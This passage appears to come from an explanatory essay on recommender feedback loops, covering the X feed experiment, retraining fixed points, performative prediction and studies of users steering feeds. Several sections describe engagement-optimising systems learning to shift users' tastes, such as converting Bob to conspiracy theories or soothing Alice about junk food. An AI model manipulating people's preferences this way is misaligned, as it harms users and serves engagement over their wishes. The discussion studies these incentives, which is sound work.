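A later experiment on X suggests why removing a ranking may have so little effect on attitudes. X let people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid participants to stay on one or the other, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

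People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more (by 0.14 SD) and took more conservative positions on policy and current events (by 0.12 SD). Of this group, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Moving in the other direction had no significant effect on attitudes or on the accounts people followed. Neither switch significantly changed party loyalty, hostility between parties or satisfaction with life.

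Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. An algorithm shows a user an account, she follows it, and its posts keep appearing after she switches the algorithm off. This may be why the chronological feeds of 2020 left attitudes unchanged. The groups might also have differed from the start, because the 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed had to select it themselves. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the difference, but the groups may still have differed in unmeasured traits.

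This makes the Twitter audit harder to interpret, because the audit treated the chronological timeline as a record of users' own choices. If the ranking had already influenced whom people followed, some of its effects would have been present in both timelines, and comparing the two would have missed them. On X, people assigned to the algorithmic feed ended up with 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

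In the same experiment, news organisations wrote 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones, while entertainment accounts and political activists had a larger share of the algorithmic feeds. Yet 68% of the participants who normally used the algorithmic feed said they used X for hard news. The algorithm may have misread their goals, for example by treating a reader who came for news but lingered over a joke as someone who prefers jokes. But people can also get news from activists, journalists and friends, and the researchers did not ask whether participants missed the news organisations' posts.

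The researchers worked without X's cooperation, so for most participants they had to rely on self-reports of whether they had kept to the assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time.

### How much users' ratings can prove

How well people rate a personalised feed depends partly on what they are asked. In the experiment reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people enjoyed recommendations based on their actual preferences more than those based on their ideal preferences, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

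In the Twitter audit, researchers asked participants whether they wanted "tweets like" the one on the screen. A participant might say no because she dislikes the author, is tired of the topic or has already seen the news, and each reason would require a different change to the ranking. Participants may also have grown tired after 20 tweets, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed the attention checks.

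Social desirability is a greater worry, because the algorithm's tweets were angrier and people may not like to admit that they enjoy anger. This could make the political tweets seem less welcome than they were. But if participants had mainly wanted to appear fair-minded, they would probably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as attacks on their own side. They mostly rejected attacks on their own side, which makes it more plausible that they were saying what they wanted.

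Readers also judged how angry or hostile each tweet's author was, and those judgements could depend on whose side the reader was on. The researchers had GPT-4 label the same tweets and got similar results, which supports the finding that the algorithm amplified hostility. However, GPT-4's labels cannot show whether readers wanted to see those tweets.

### Misreading and social harm

Whether a feed misreads its users is a separate question from whether it harms society. If the runner's feed keeps showing her the councillor and she wishes it wouldn't, it has misread her even if her politics never change. If she sincerely wants only posts by people who agree with her, a feed that provides them has read her correctly, whatever effect that has on her opinion of everyone else. The stated-preference timeline somewhat resembled this second case, since it fitted users' wishes better but showed them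 less from their opponents.

The attitude experiments therefore bear mainly on social harm. Engagement ranking may have misread users in 2020 even though the experiments found no effect on their attitudes. The conservative shift on X in 2023 does not prove that ranking misread users, because the people whose views shifted may have welcomed the posts that persuaded them.

The Twitter audit provides the most direct evidence of misreading. In early 2023, a ranking that learned from users' behaviour selected political tweets that people wanted less than the newest ones from accounts they followed. The gap was modest and was based on survey answers about one kind of content on one platform. The values study is consistent with this finding and points to replies as a plausible cause, but no one has yet published a test of how changing the weight of replies in a live feed affects the share of unwanted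 posts.

Neither study had evidence from inside the company, so neither could show whether the ranking's designers had mistaken anger for interest or knew the difference and wanted the replies anyway. Bier said that X had been "aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". Once X knew this, it was no longer misreading those replies, but its users would have kept seeing the same posts until it changed the ranking.

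## How retraining and changing tastes make a mismatch stable

A provider that notices a misreading can correct it, as X apparently did with angry replies. Often nobody notices, and two kinds of feedback loop can then keep the misreading in place. In one, the system changes the data it learns from while the user's tastes stay the same, and in the other it changes those tastes.

The two loops can produce identical logs. Suppose celebrity news made up a fifth of the runner's briefing in January and half of it by June, and she now opens more of it than ever. She may still want only a fifth and open the rest because it is what the assistant shows her. Or six months of celebrity news may have made her fond of it. If the assistant went back to January's mix, she would be relieved in the first case and disappointed in the second.

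### A loop with fixed tastes

Assume that the runner wants 20% of her cards to be celebrity news and that this never changes. Her clicks depend partly on her tastes and partly on what the assistant shows her:

gossip's share of her clicks = 0.2 + 0.6 × gossip's share of the cards

These numbers are invented, and the rule can hold only in the middle of the range, because she can't open a card the assistant hasn't shown her. Each week, engineers retrain the assistant on the past week's clicks. It treats those clicks as a measure of her tastes, so if 32% of them were on gossip, 32% of the cards it shows her the next week are gossip.

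| Week | Gossip shown (also the forecast of her clicks) | Gossip clicked | Forecast error, in points | Excess over what she wants, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 32% | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 32% | 39.2% | 7.2 | 12 |
| 3 | 39.2% | 43.5% | 4.3 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 43.5% | 46.1% | 2.6 | 23.5 |
| In the long run | 50% | 50% | 0 | 30 |

At 50%, retraining changes nothing, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Such a state is called a fixed point. Each retraining closes 40% of the remaining distance to it, so after seven rounds the briefing is within one percentage point of 50%.

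Retraining in this example corrects errors towards the wrong share of gossip, 50%. If an engineer reset the share to 20%, it would climb back to 50% over the following weeks. If the briefing had started at 80%, the same loop would have brought it down to 68%, then 61%, and on towards 50%, which would have been an improvement.

How far the briefing settles from what she wants depends on how strongly exposure affects her clicks. If the 0.6 in the rule were 0.1, the briefing would settle at 22% gossip, close to what she wants. With 0.3 it would settle at 29%, and with 0.75 it would settle at 80%.

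### Why accuracy gives no warning

Engineers commonly check a model by comparing its forecasts with what users then do. In the table, the forecast error falls every week while the briefing gets worse. Once the share reaches 50%, the forecast is exactly right, and another year of clicks would continue to match it.

A finer measure does little better. If the engineers score the forecast on every click by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for gossip, 0 for anything else), the average rises slightly, from 0.232 in the first week to 0.25 at the fixed point, because a click that goes to gossip half the time is as hard to predict as a coin toss. But no other constant forecast would score better on the same log, so the engineers would probably conclude that her clicks had become noisier. They also couldn't tell from the average whether to add or remove gossip, because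 it is 0.232 both when gossip makes up 20% of the briefing and when it makes up 80%.

They could detect the effect of exposure with an experiment. If they showed her 30% gossip one week and 60% the next, her clicks on gossip would rise from 38% to 56%, or 18 points for 30 extra points of exposure. They would then know that her clicks depend heavily on what is on the screen. They still wouldn't know that she wants 20%, because they can't infer that from her clicks at any setting of the briefing without assuming something about why she clicks.

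### Stable and optimal predictions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once the model is in use. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts each data point. Two kinds of model then deserve separate names:

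- A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that it has itself produced. Retraining it on those data returns the same model.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss when every model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. This average is called the performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version of their example, the coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μ + εθ and the model forecasts 0.5 + θ. Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable setting is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3:

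| Model | Forecast of heads | Actual rate of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model is wrong about the coin by 7.5 points, yet it has the lower error because its exaggerated prediction pushes the coin further from 50:50, which makes the coin easier to predict. If the coin were a person, part of the better score would come from making her more predictable.

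### When retraining converges

Retraining settles down if the data do not change too much in response to the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model if ε is less than γ/β. The sensitivity ε is how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change. The curvature γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss bends upwards around its minimum.

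The proof compares two models before and after retraining. Each model produces its own data, and these datasets differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. Because the loss curves upwards, a small difference in the data can move the best-fitting model only a little. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining brings models from all starting points together. For the runner's briefing with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.6, so the gap in the table shrinks by a factor of 0.6 with each retraining.

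Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic app could have this problem if everyone avoided whichever bridge it predicted would be busy. Weak sensitivity alone isn't enough to make retraining settle. If the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, retraining can keep jumping between the two ends of the range however small ε is. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restated the theory so that the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its internal settings. This is closer to how a feed works, because users respond to what they see on the screen, not to the model's weights.

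Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every stable point lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When ε is small, retraining therefore ends up nearly optimal for prediction. For the briefing, the bound is 2 × 2 × 0.6/2 = 1.2, which is wider than the range of possible shares and so guarantees nothing. The briefing settles at the share where the performative risk is highest. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses an example in which retraining converges to that highest-risk point whenever ε lies between half of γ/β and γ/β, a range that includes the briefing's 0.6.

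### What the theory leaves out

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), a paper on detecting when a model's own predictions are changing its data, says that a stable model "appears optimal on the distribution it gives rise to". The runner's briefing appears optimal in this way at 50% gossip, but the definitions of a stable model and an optimal model don't refer to what she wants.

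According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction assumes that people's data respond smoothly to a model, whereas other approaches start from people's utility functions. The theory is widely applicable because nobody has to explain why the data change, but for the same reason we can't use it to determine whether a change made anyone better off. For example, moving the briefing from its stable point to one with lower risk could mean reducing gossip to 20%, which she would like, or increasing it to 80%, which she wouldn't.

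The loss function can be anything, including the runner's dissatisfaction, in which case the performatively optimal briefing would be the best one for her. But that requires a measure of her dissatisfaction, and the assistant was using clicks because it had none.

### Learners with a wrong model

The briefing goes wrong because the assistant's model of the runner leaves out what is on the screen. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) studied learners of this kind, whose models exclude the truth from the start. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner acts in the best way given its beliefs, and those beliefs are the ones its model allows that best fit the data its own actions produce. The paper measures fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the believed probabilities equal the true ones and grows as they differ. It also proves that if the learner's behaviour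 settles, it settles in such an equilibrium.

The briefing at 50% gossip fits this definition. The assistant assumes that gossip gets a constant share of the runner's clicks, and the best estimate of that share from the log it has produced is 50%. If it aims to match its estimate of her tastes, it should show 50% gossip.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students after each performance. The students' results are independent draws from a bell curve, and nothing she says affects them. A better result usually follows a poor one, and a worse result usually follows a good one, because the first result was unusual. The instructor doesn't know this, so she concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. Suppose criticising above-average work harms her reputation by twice the work's distance above the average. According to their formula, she will end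 up criticising about 81% of performances. Students she criticises then improve by 0.33 standard deviations on average, and those she praises get worse by 1.43, so her experience keeps supporting her theory.

Experimentation wouldn't necessarily help the runner. It helps when a learner is wrong only because it never tries the alternative, like the assistant that never put the training card at the top. An occasional shuffle would supply the missing data. But a learner with the wrong model can experiment forever and still be wrong. If the assistant alternated between 40% and 60% gossip, the runner's clicks on it would alternate between 44% and 56%. An assistant that models her taste as constant would average these and go back to 50%, because its model can't represent the effect of exposure, even though the log shows it.

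Such a learner's errors are sometimes visible. In another example, a seller can charge 2 or 10, and sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one. Her model doesn't allow demand to fall as steeply as it does. In equilibrium she charges 10 one time in 36 and expects to sell about 6.7 units when she does. That forecast stays wrong however long she trades, so someone who compared it with her sales could see that the model was at fault.

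A wrong model may also do no harm. Esponda and Pouzo describe two workers who misunderstand a progressive tax. One mistakes her average tax rate for the rate on her next pound of income, so she works too much. The other wrongly believes that the rate on extra income is the same at every income, but her estimate of it is right on average around the income she actually earns, so she works exactly the right amount. Similarly, an assistant with a crude theory of the runner might still choose the right cards if the theory's errors don't affect that choice.

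### When recommendations change tastes

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model always produces the same data, regardless of what came before it. This rules out the second loop, in which a user's present tastes depend on what she has already seen.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user's tastes and each item's features as arrows of length 1. The user's rating of an item is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After she sees an item, her arrow turns towards it if she liked it and away from it if she didn't:

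new tastes ∝ old tastes + η × rating × item

Here η sets how impressionable she is, and ∝ means the result is scaled back to length 1. The table shows how the rating changes when a service keeps recommending the same item to someone with η = 0.1.

| Times recommended | Rating, if she mildly likes it | Rating, if she mildly dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| 20 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
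| 30 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

In this model, a service can easily get high ratings by finding one item the user likes slightly and recommending it forever. Its total loss compared with perfect ratings stays bounded however long it runs. Asking the user for a rating might expose the problem in the first loop, but it would not here, because by the thirtieth recommendation she sincerely loves the item.

Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a different goal, leaving the user's tastes unchanged. If the catalogue is varied enough, a service can recommend a mix of items whose effects on her tastes roughly cancel out. To do this, it needs to know her original tastes. Under some conditions it can work these out from her reactions, even though each item it shows her also changes her tastes slightly. This effect doesn't depend on personalisation. In earlier models that they build on, everyone sees the same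 content, and the audience still splits into two opposed camps.

Some changes in taste may be hard to reverse. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) models a user whose choices depend on the share of each kind of item in her past choices. If 900 of her first 1,000 choices were gossip, she would have to choose something else 800 times in a row to bring its share down to half. Agarwal and Brown show that requiring the service to keep her choices varied makes it easier for the service to learn and earn well, because it keeps her out of patterns that are difficult to leave.

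A safety rule can fail if it ignores changing tastes. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) models a service that never recommends harmful items, but a user who finds nothing she wants there may look elsewhere and come across some. If her tastes are fixed, every extra click on the service keeps her away from harm. The ranking that gets the most clicks is therefore also the safest, and adding a harm penalty of any size to the objective does not change the ranking.

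If a user's tastes can change, the items she is most likely to click may also lead her to like similar but harmful ones. Suppose she leaves the service on 20% of visits and 5% of what she then picks is harmful, so 1% of visits are harmful. More gripping recommendations might halve the visits on which she leaves to 10% but triple the harmful share of what she picks to 15%. Clicks would go up, but harmful visits would also rise, to 1.5%. Chee and colleagues tested policies that account for changing tastes in a partly simulated setting based on real film ratings, using IMDb's parental guidance to label harmful films. Their policies did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm.

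### Why influence pays over a long horizon

None of these services set out to change their users, but a system that optimises engagement over a long period can have an incentive to do so, as *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because there is more content for them or because people who hold them strongly click more. Good advice on half-marathons is limited, for example, while new gossip appears every day. A system that counts clicks over the next year might therefore gain a lot by turning a runner into a gossip reader, although one that counts only the next click would gain nothing. The system would not have to represent the runner's tastes at all, since training by trial and error favours whatever behaviour leads to more clicks later.

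Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates the experience −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each new one +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original views. Counting 0 for a day without conspiracy theories, the totals for showing him one every day are:

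| Days counted | Total |
|---|---|
| 1 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | +100 |
| 30 | +2,800 |

Any system that looks more than two days ahead will therefore convert him. Shortening the horizon removes this incentive. But according to the 2024 paper, a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people, and a system without any such incentive can still change their tastes by accident.

### Which version of the user should judge

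Bob's original self would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while his later self would want it always to show them. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues argue that choosing between the standards is a moral decision that can't be settled mathematically.

The totals in the table score each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, which rewards the conversion. Scoring every moment by his original preferences would protect him, but it could also trap someone who started out badly. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient approves of in the first week might keep encouraging his unhealthy habits of thought after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Scoring by final preferences has a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and refuse any later requests for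 junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up content with her diet, but this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

They compared eight such standards, including some of their own, and found a flaw in each. Some reward influence that people might object to. Others are so cautious that they require the assistant to do nothing in many situations.

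Most readers will side with the original Bob, but that may be because of the story's details rather than its structure. If the content were piano practice, which beginners often hate and pianists love, a system with the same numbers would be a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point and conclude that the right standard sometimes can't be determined from a case's formal description.

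Franklin and colleagues suggest looking at how a taste came about as well as who holds it. People also have preferences about how their tastes change, which the paper calls preference-change preferences. Someone may be glad that a friend taught her to like opera but resent a habit she picked up from a feature designed to bypass her judgement. The account of autonomy they cite treats manipulation and induced addiction as unacceptable because the person can't properly understand why she wants what she wants. It accepts learning and deliberate work on one's character. This distinction would help with Alice's case if the assistant had reassured her with false claims about her diet. It helps less with the runner's briefing, where nobody deceived the runner and she could see every card.

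### Evidence from simulations

Most of the evidence on changing tastes comes from simulated users. In the 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues compared how users' tastes evolved under several recommenders. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement made nearly everyone's tastes converge. One that optimized only for the next click did the same to a lesser degree.

They judged these changes partly against what they call natural preference shifts, the way tastes would drift if users saw random items. By their measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than a version they had penalised for moving users away from safe shifts. The penalised version still generated engagement. The benchmark is deliberately cautious, and it would count against a service that introduced someone to music she came to love but would not have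 found by chance.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a recommender that treats users' tastes as fixed, even though its suggestions shift those tastes towards the suggested items. Under certain conditions it still learned users' tastes correctly, but by then it had partly created them. The more it relied on its existing estimates, and the less it tried other items, the more it could polarise its users.

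All these results depend on the assumed rule for how tastes change. If the rule makes tastes drift towards what people see, a simulation can show how strongly different designs exploit the drift, but it can't show that real people's tastes drift this way.

### The 2025 ranking experiments

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested a feedback loop on real people. They first showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles in random order, in May and June 2025. Each list covered a single news event, with sources ranging from far left to far right. Participants picked one article to read, then reported whether they would like or share it on social media.

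An article was about 9% more likely to be clicked for each place higher it ranked, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the tenth. People preferred articles from their own side. About half of those with strong views said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of the others.

In the second experiment, 1,534 people saw rankings that changed as earlier participants clicked. Half of the rankings counted every click equally and were the same for everyone. The other half were separate for left, centre and right participants, ignored clicks from the other groups, and counted a click followed by a like or share 101 times as much as a click alone.

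With the engagement ranking, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and centrist articles lost 15% to 20% of their clicks. Centrist participants' clicking did not change significantly. The equal-click ranking had put centrist articles near the top, at an average position of 2.4. In the engagement ranking for the right, far-right articles had an average position of 3.2. In the one for the left, moderate articles stayed ahead of far-left ones, with average positions of 3.3 and 4.1. The same crowd could therefore settle on quite different rankings, depending on what the ranking counted.

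This was a loop of the first kind, but it ran through a group of people instead of one person. Each participant saw each topic only once, so nobody had time to acquire new tastes. A few people with strong views moved an article up, and later participants clicked on it partly because it was higher.

The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes and shares at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. In the researchers' simulations, both mattered, but personalisation mattered more. Each topic had only three rankings of each kind, too few for a significance test that treats each ranking as one observation. The tests that found differences used single clicks or blocks of clicks as observations, although these influence one another. The effect also varied by topic. Extreme reading did not rise significantly on climate change, and polarisation did not rise on gender policy.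 Participants had to click on something, and the likes and shares were hypothetical.

D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people read but did not ask whether it was what they wanted. Their experiment shows that a feedback loop can move a ranking and people's clicks together, which is one part of a stable mismatch.

### What field evidence has yet to show

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate people's preferences in practice. The seven-week experiment on X comes closest to doing so among the field studies described earlier, since it suggests that a feed can have lasting effects. It doesn't show that users became easier to satisfy, or that the ranking system learned to change them because doing so improved its results.

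To show the whole process in a deployed feed, researchers would need a record of users' tastes from before they joined, a comparison group with a different ranking, and months of retraining on each group's own data. Ordinary A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on random groups of users, often don't meet these requirements. If engineers train one model on data from both groups, each group's clicks affect what the other sees, and the test will understate the effect of switching all users from one version to the other.

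### When loops correct themselves

When a user's tastes are fixed, a retraining loop ends up serving her well if two conditions hold. First, when the cards match the mix she wants, her clicks must match it too, so that retraining doesn't change it. Second, an extra percentage point of exposure must change her click share by less than a point, so that the system returns to that mix after a disturbance. The runner's briefing meets only the second condition, because when gossip makes up 20% of the cards, the share she wants, it gets 32% of her clicks.

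Boredom can help with the second condition. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people soon tire of recommendations that are too alike, and this boredom makes the feedback negative. Suppose gossip's share of the runner's clicks were 0.32 − 0.6 × its share of the cards. Starting from 40%, gossip's share of the briefing would move to 8%, then 27%, 16% and 23%, and eventually settle at the 20% she wants. But boredom alone doesn't guarantee that it settles at the share she wants. With 0.48 in place of 0.32, it would settle just as reliably at 30%.

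In the model of Chee and colleagues, each user's inherent tastes keep pulling her back, so recommendations can shift her only so far. The strength of this pull in real people probably differs between a passing interest in celebrity divorces and a political conviction, but the models assume a value for it.

Evidence that doesn't depend on what the assistant shows can improve the outcome too. If the engineers gave equal weight to the runner's clicks and her statement that she wants 20% gossip, the briefing would settle at 29% gossip instead of 50%. This works only while her tastes stay fixed. Once the gossip has changed them, she will say she wants more as the briefing shows her more, and the statement she made in January may be the only remaining sign of the change.

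## Why users, creators and providers may all stay put

In the retraining loops, the runner reacted to whatever was on her screen. Real users can also skip a card they would enjoy to avoid getting twenty more like it. Publishers adapt to the ranking, and providers can change it. A mismatch may still last if each party is doing the best it can given what the others do.

Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody would gain by changing course alone. It can be bad for everyone. Suppose two channels about running compete for 100 viewers, and each can give its videos plain titles or teasing ones. A teasing title takes viewers from a plain rival, but the effort of thinking it up is equivalent to losing five viewers. The table shows what a channel earns, using invented numbers.

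| | Rival uses plain titles | Rival uses teasing titles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain titles | 50 | 30 |
| Teasing titles | 65 | 45 |

A channel earns 15 more with teasing titles than with plain ones, whatever its rival does. Both channels therefore use teasing titles and earn 45 each, although they would earn 50 each if both used plain titles. If only one switched to plain titles, its earnings would drop to 30.

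### Steering a feed by refusing

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) analyses a game between users and an algorithm that maximises engagement. As in the two-selves model, the user's reflective self decides whether to open an item and her impulsive self decides how long she stays. Users move first by committing to how often they will open each kind of item. The algorithm then chooses the items that bring the most engagement given those commitments.

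Suppose the feed has two kinds of video. Gossip (item *a*) is more tempting, and the runner stays two minutes whenever she opens it. Training (item *b*) holds her for one minute but gives her a higher reward, *r*(*b*) = 1.0 compared with *r*(*a*) = 0.8. Other users do prefer gossip. The algorithm initially estimates which kind of user she is from each kind's share of the population, then updates the estimate after each video.

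By opening gossip less than half the time, she can make it bring less than the one minute that training brings on average. If enough users like her do this, an algorithm that considers only the next video will start with training. Suppose they make up 60% of users and refuse all gossip, while everyone else opens everything. Gossip then brings 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 minutes per user and training brings 1, so the algorithm will start with training. If they make up only 10%, gossip brings 1.8 minutes even when they all refuse it, and the algorithm will start with gossip.

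In the second case, the runner has to give something up to show what she wants. Gossip lovers never refuse gossip, so a single refusal identifies her, and the algorithm shows her training videos from then on. She loses 0.8 on the first video and gains 0.2 on each later one.

| Videos she takes into account | Total if she refuses gossip | Total if she opens it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.2 |
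| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 100 | 99 | 80 |

The runner benefits from refusing only if she looks more than five videos ahead. Shirali proved that, for users too rare to steer the algorithm by partial engagement, refusing is worthwhile only if the planning horizon exceeds *r*(*b*)/(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)), which here is 1/0.2 = 5. The proof discounts later videos gradually instead of counting a fixed number of them. If each video counts γ times as much as the one before, the horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so the runner's γ must be above 0.8.

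If she looks only four videos ahead, she opens all the gossip, and showing her anything else would not serve the algorithm's objective any better. Over 100 videos, this leaves her 19 worse off than if she had refused the first. Although she moved first, her choices end up serving that objective. Her log also looks the same as a gossip lover's, so retraining on it would not reveal the problem.

The condition is hardest to meet when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. She would need a horizon of 20 if gossip were worth 0.95 to her, but only 1.25 if it were worth 0.2. In this model, a patient user easily escapes large losses per video and is trapped mostly by small ones that add up. This assumes that her reflective self knows both rewards and controls what she opens. Someone who opens gossip on impulse could lose more on each video.

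Shirali also treats all users of one type as a single player, but in reality the runner can't commit on behalf of everyone like her. If the others open all the gossip, the algorithm has no data on training lovers who refuse it, and may not infer from her refusal that she is one.

### A button for "not this"

A "not this" button would make it easier for the runner to identify herself. Suppose the effort of pressing it subtracts 0.1 from her total. She can press it and still open the gossip video almost half the time, which gives her about 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 from that first video instead of nothing. Over *T* videos she gets 0.3 + (*T* − 1), compared with 0.8*T* if she opens all the gossip. The first total is larger when *T* exceeds 3.5, so the button reduces the horizon she needs from 5 to 3.5.

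She still has to refuse gossip more than half the time, because this algorithm uses her press of the "not this" button as evidence of what kind of user she is, not as an instruction. It then shows her whatever will hold her attention longest. If she pressed the button but kept opening every gossip video, gossip would still bring two minutes of viewing, compared with one for training.

The easier the button is to press, the more it helps. A button that took no effort to press would cut the required horizon to 3, while one that took an effort of 0.4 would leave it at 5. A provider may therefore remove most of the button's value by hiding it three menus deep.

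### Whether people try to steer

The game assumes that users think about how their behaviour will affect their future feed. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users. Nearly 60% said they did things to influence their future feed. Some watched boring videos to the end because they wanted more from the same category. About 30% said they would watch more kinds of video in a private mode that TikTok didn't learn from, in some cases because they feared the videos would otherwise clog their feed.

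People may not do what they say in surveys, so Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, ran an experiment with a music player they built. They analysed how 657 people behaved in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random throughout, so any differences between groups had to come from what the researchers told each group.

The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

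Participants who had heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who had heard about listening time rated 6.4. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped three more within the first five seconds. Those expecting recommendations seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm faster.

Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the group told about listening time gave fewer likes than the group told nothing, although its instructions never mentioned likes. However, if people were adapting to get better recommendations, the information should have mattered most to those who were going to receive recommendations, and the researchers found no clear sign of this. This may be because people who always try to train music services like Spotify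 did so in the study out of habit.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering the platforms they use. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points. One participant gave a thumbs up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk, and said "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that the service wouldn't pigeonhole them.

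Such behaviour makes a log harder to interpret. If a new ranking doubles the number of likes, users may be happier, or they may be working harder to correct the ranking. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) had already challenged the usual assumption that a person's reaction depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it. If the runner thinks her briefing counts taps, for example, she might avoid gossip that she would otherwise open freely.

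*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposite view and expects most users to pick what they like best at the moment. The two views are compatible if many people steer occasionally but few plan far ahead. Liking a few extra songs, for example, is much easier than refusing everything tempting for a week. The experiment shows that people adjust their behaviour to what they believe about an algorithm, but Cen and colleagues leave open whether this gets them better recommendations.

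### When everyone exaggerates

Steering can harm users even if the provider fully shares their goals. Haupt and colleagues model such a provider, a platform that first shows each user a random mix of videos, then recommends one kind of content based on what she opened. The platform assumes that her choices show what she likes, although she knows how it will use them.

In one example, a majority and a minority each have their own favourite kind of video, and both groups also enjoy mainstream ones. Suppose the runner belongs to the minority and would enjoy 90% of the mainstream videos and 90% of her group's. If she opens mainstream videos during the trial and the random mix happens to contain few of her group's, the platform may place her in the majority and show her videos she dislikes. Her best strategy is to skip all mainstream videos, which halves what she enjoys during the trial.

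If other members of a minority group hide their mainstream tastes, the platform infers that the group dislikes mainstream videos. A member who behaves sincerely then looks even more like the majority, which gives her a reason to hide her mainstream tastes too. Haupt and colleagues proved that, with two groups, each member would be at least as well off if the rest of her group stopped distorting their behaviour. But the group can't make this change one user at a time, because whoever stops first risks a feed full of the wrong videos.

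A service that showed everyone mainstream videos and learned nothing about its users would please both groups 90% of the time and give nobody a reason to hide their tastes. A less drastic remedy is for the platform to promise not to count mainstream videos when it infers tastes, like an automatic incognito mode. If users believed the promise, they could watch those videos safely, though the platform would have less information and might put some users in the wrong group.

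Some users already try to act together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies movements whose members interact with content they think a platform suppresses, to get it recommended to others. In its survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had opened or avoided something to influence other people's feeds. A coordinated group can do what Shirali's rare user can't, but its members' clicks also become a less accurate guide to what they enjoy.

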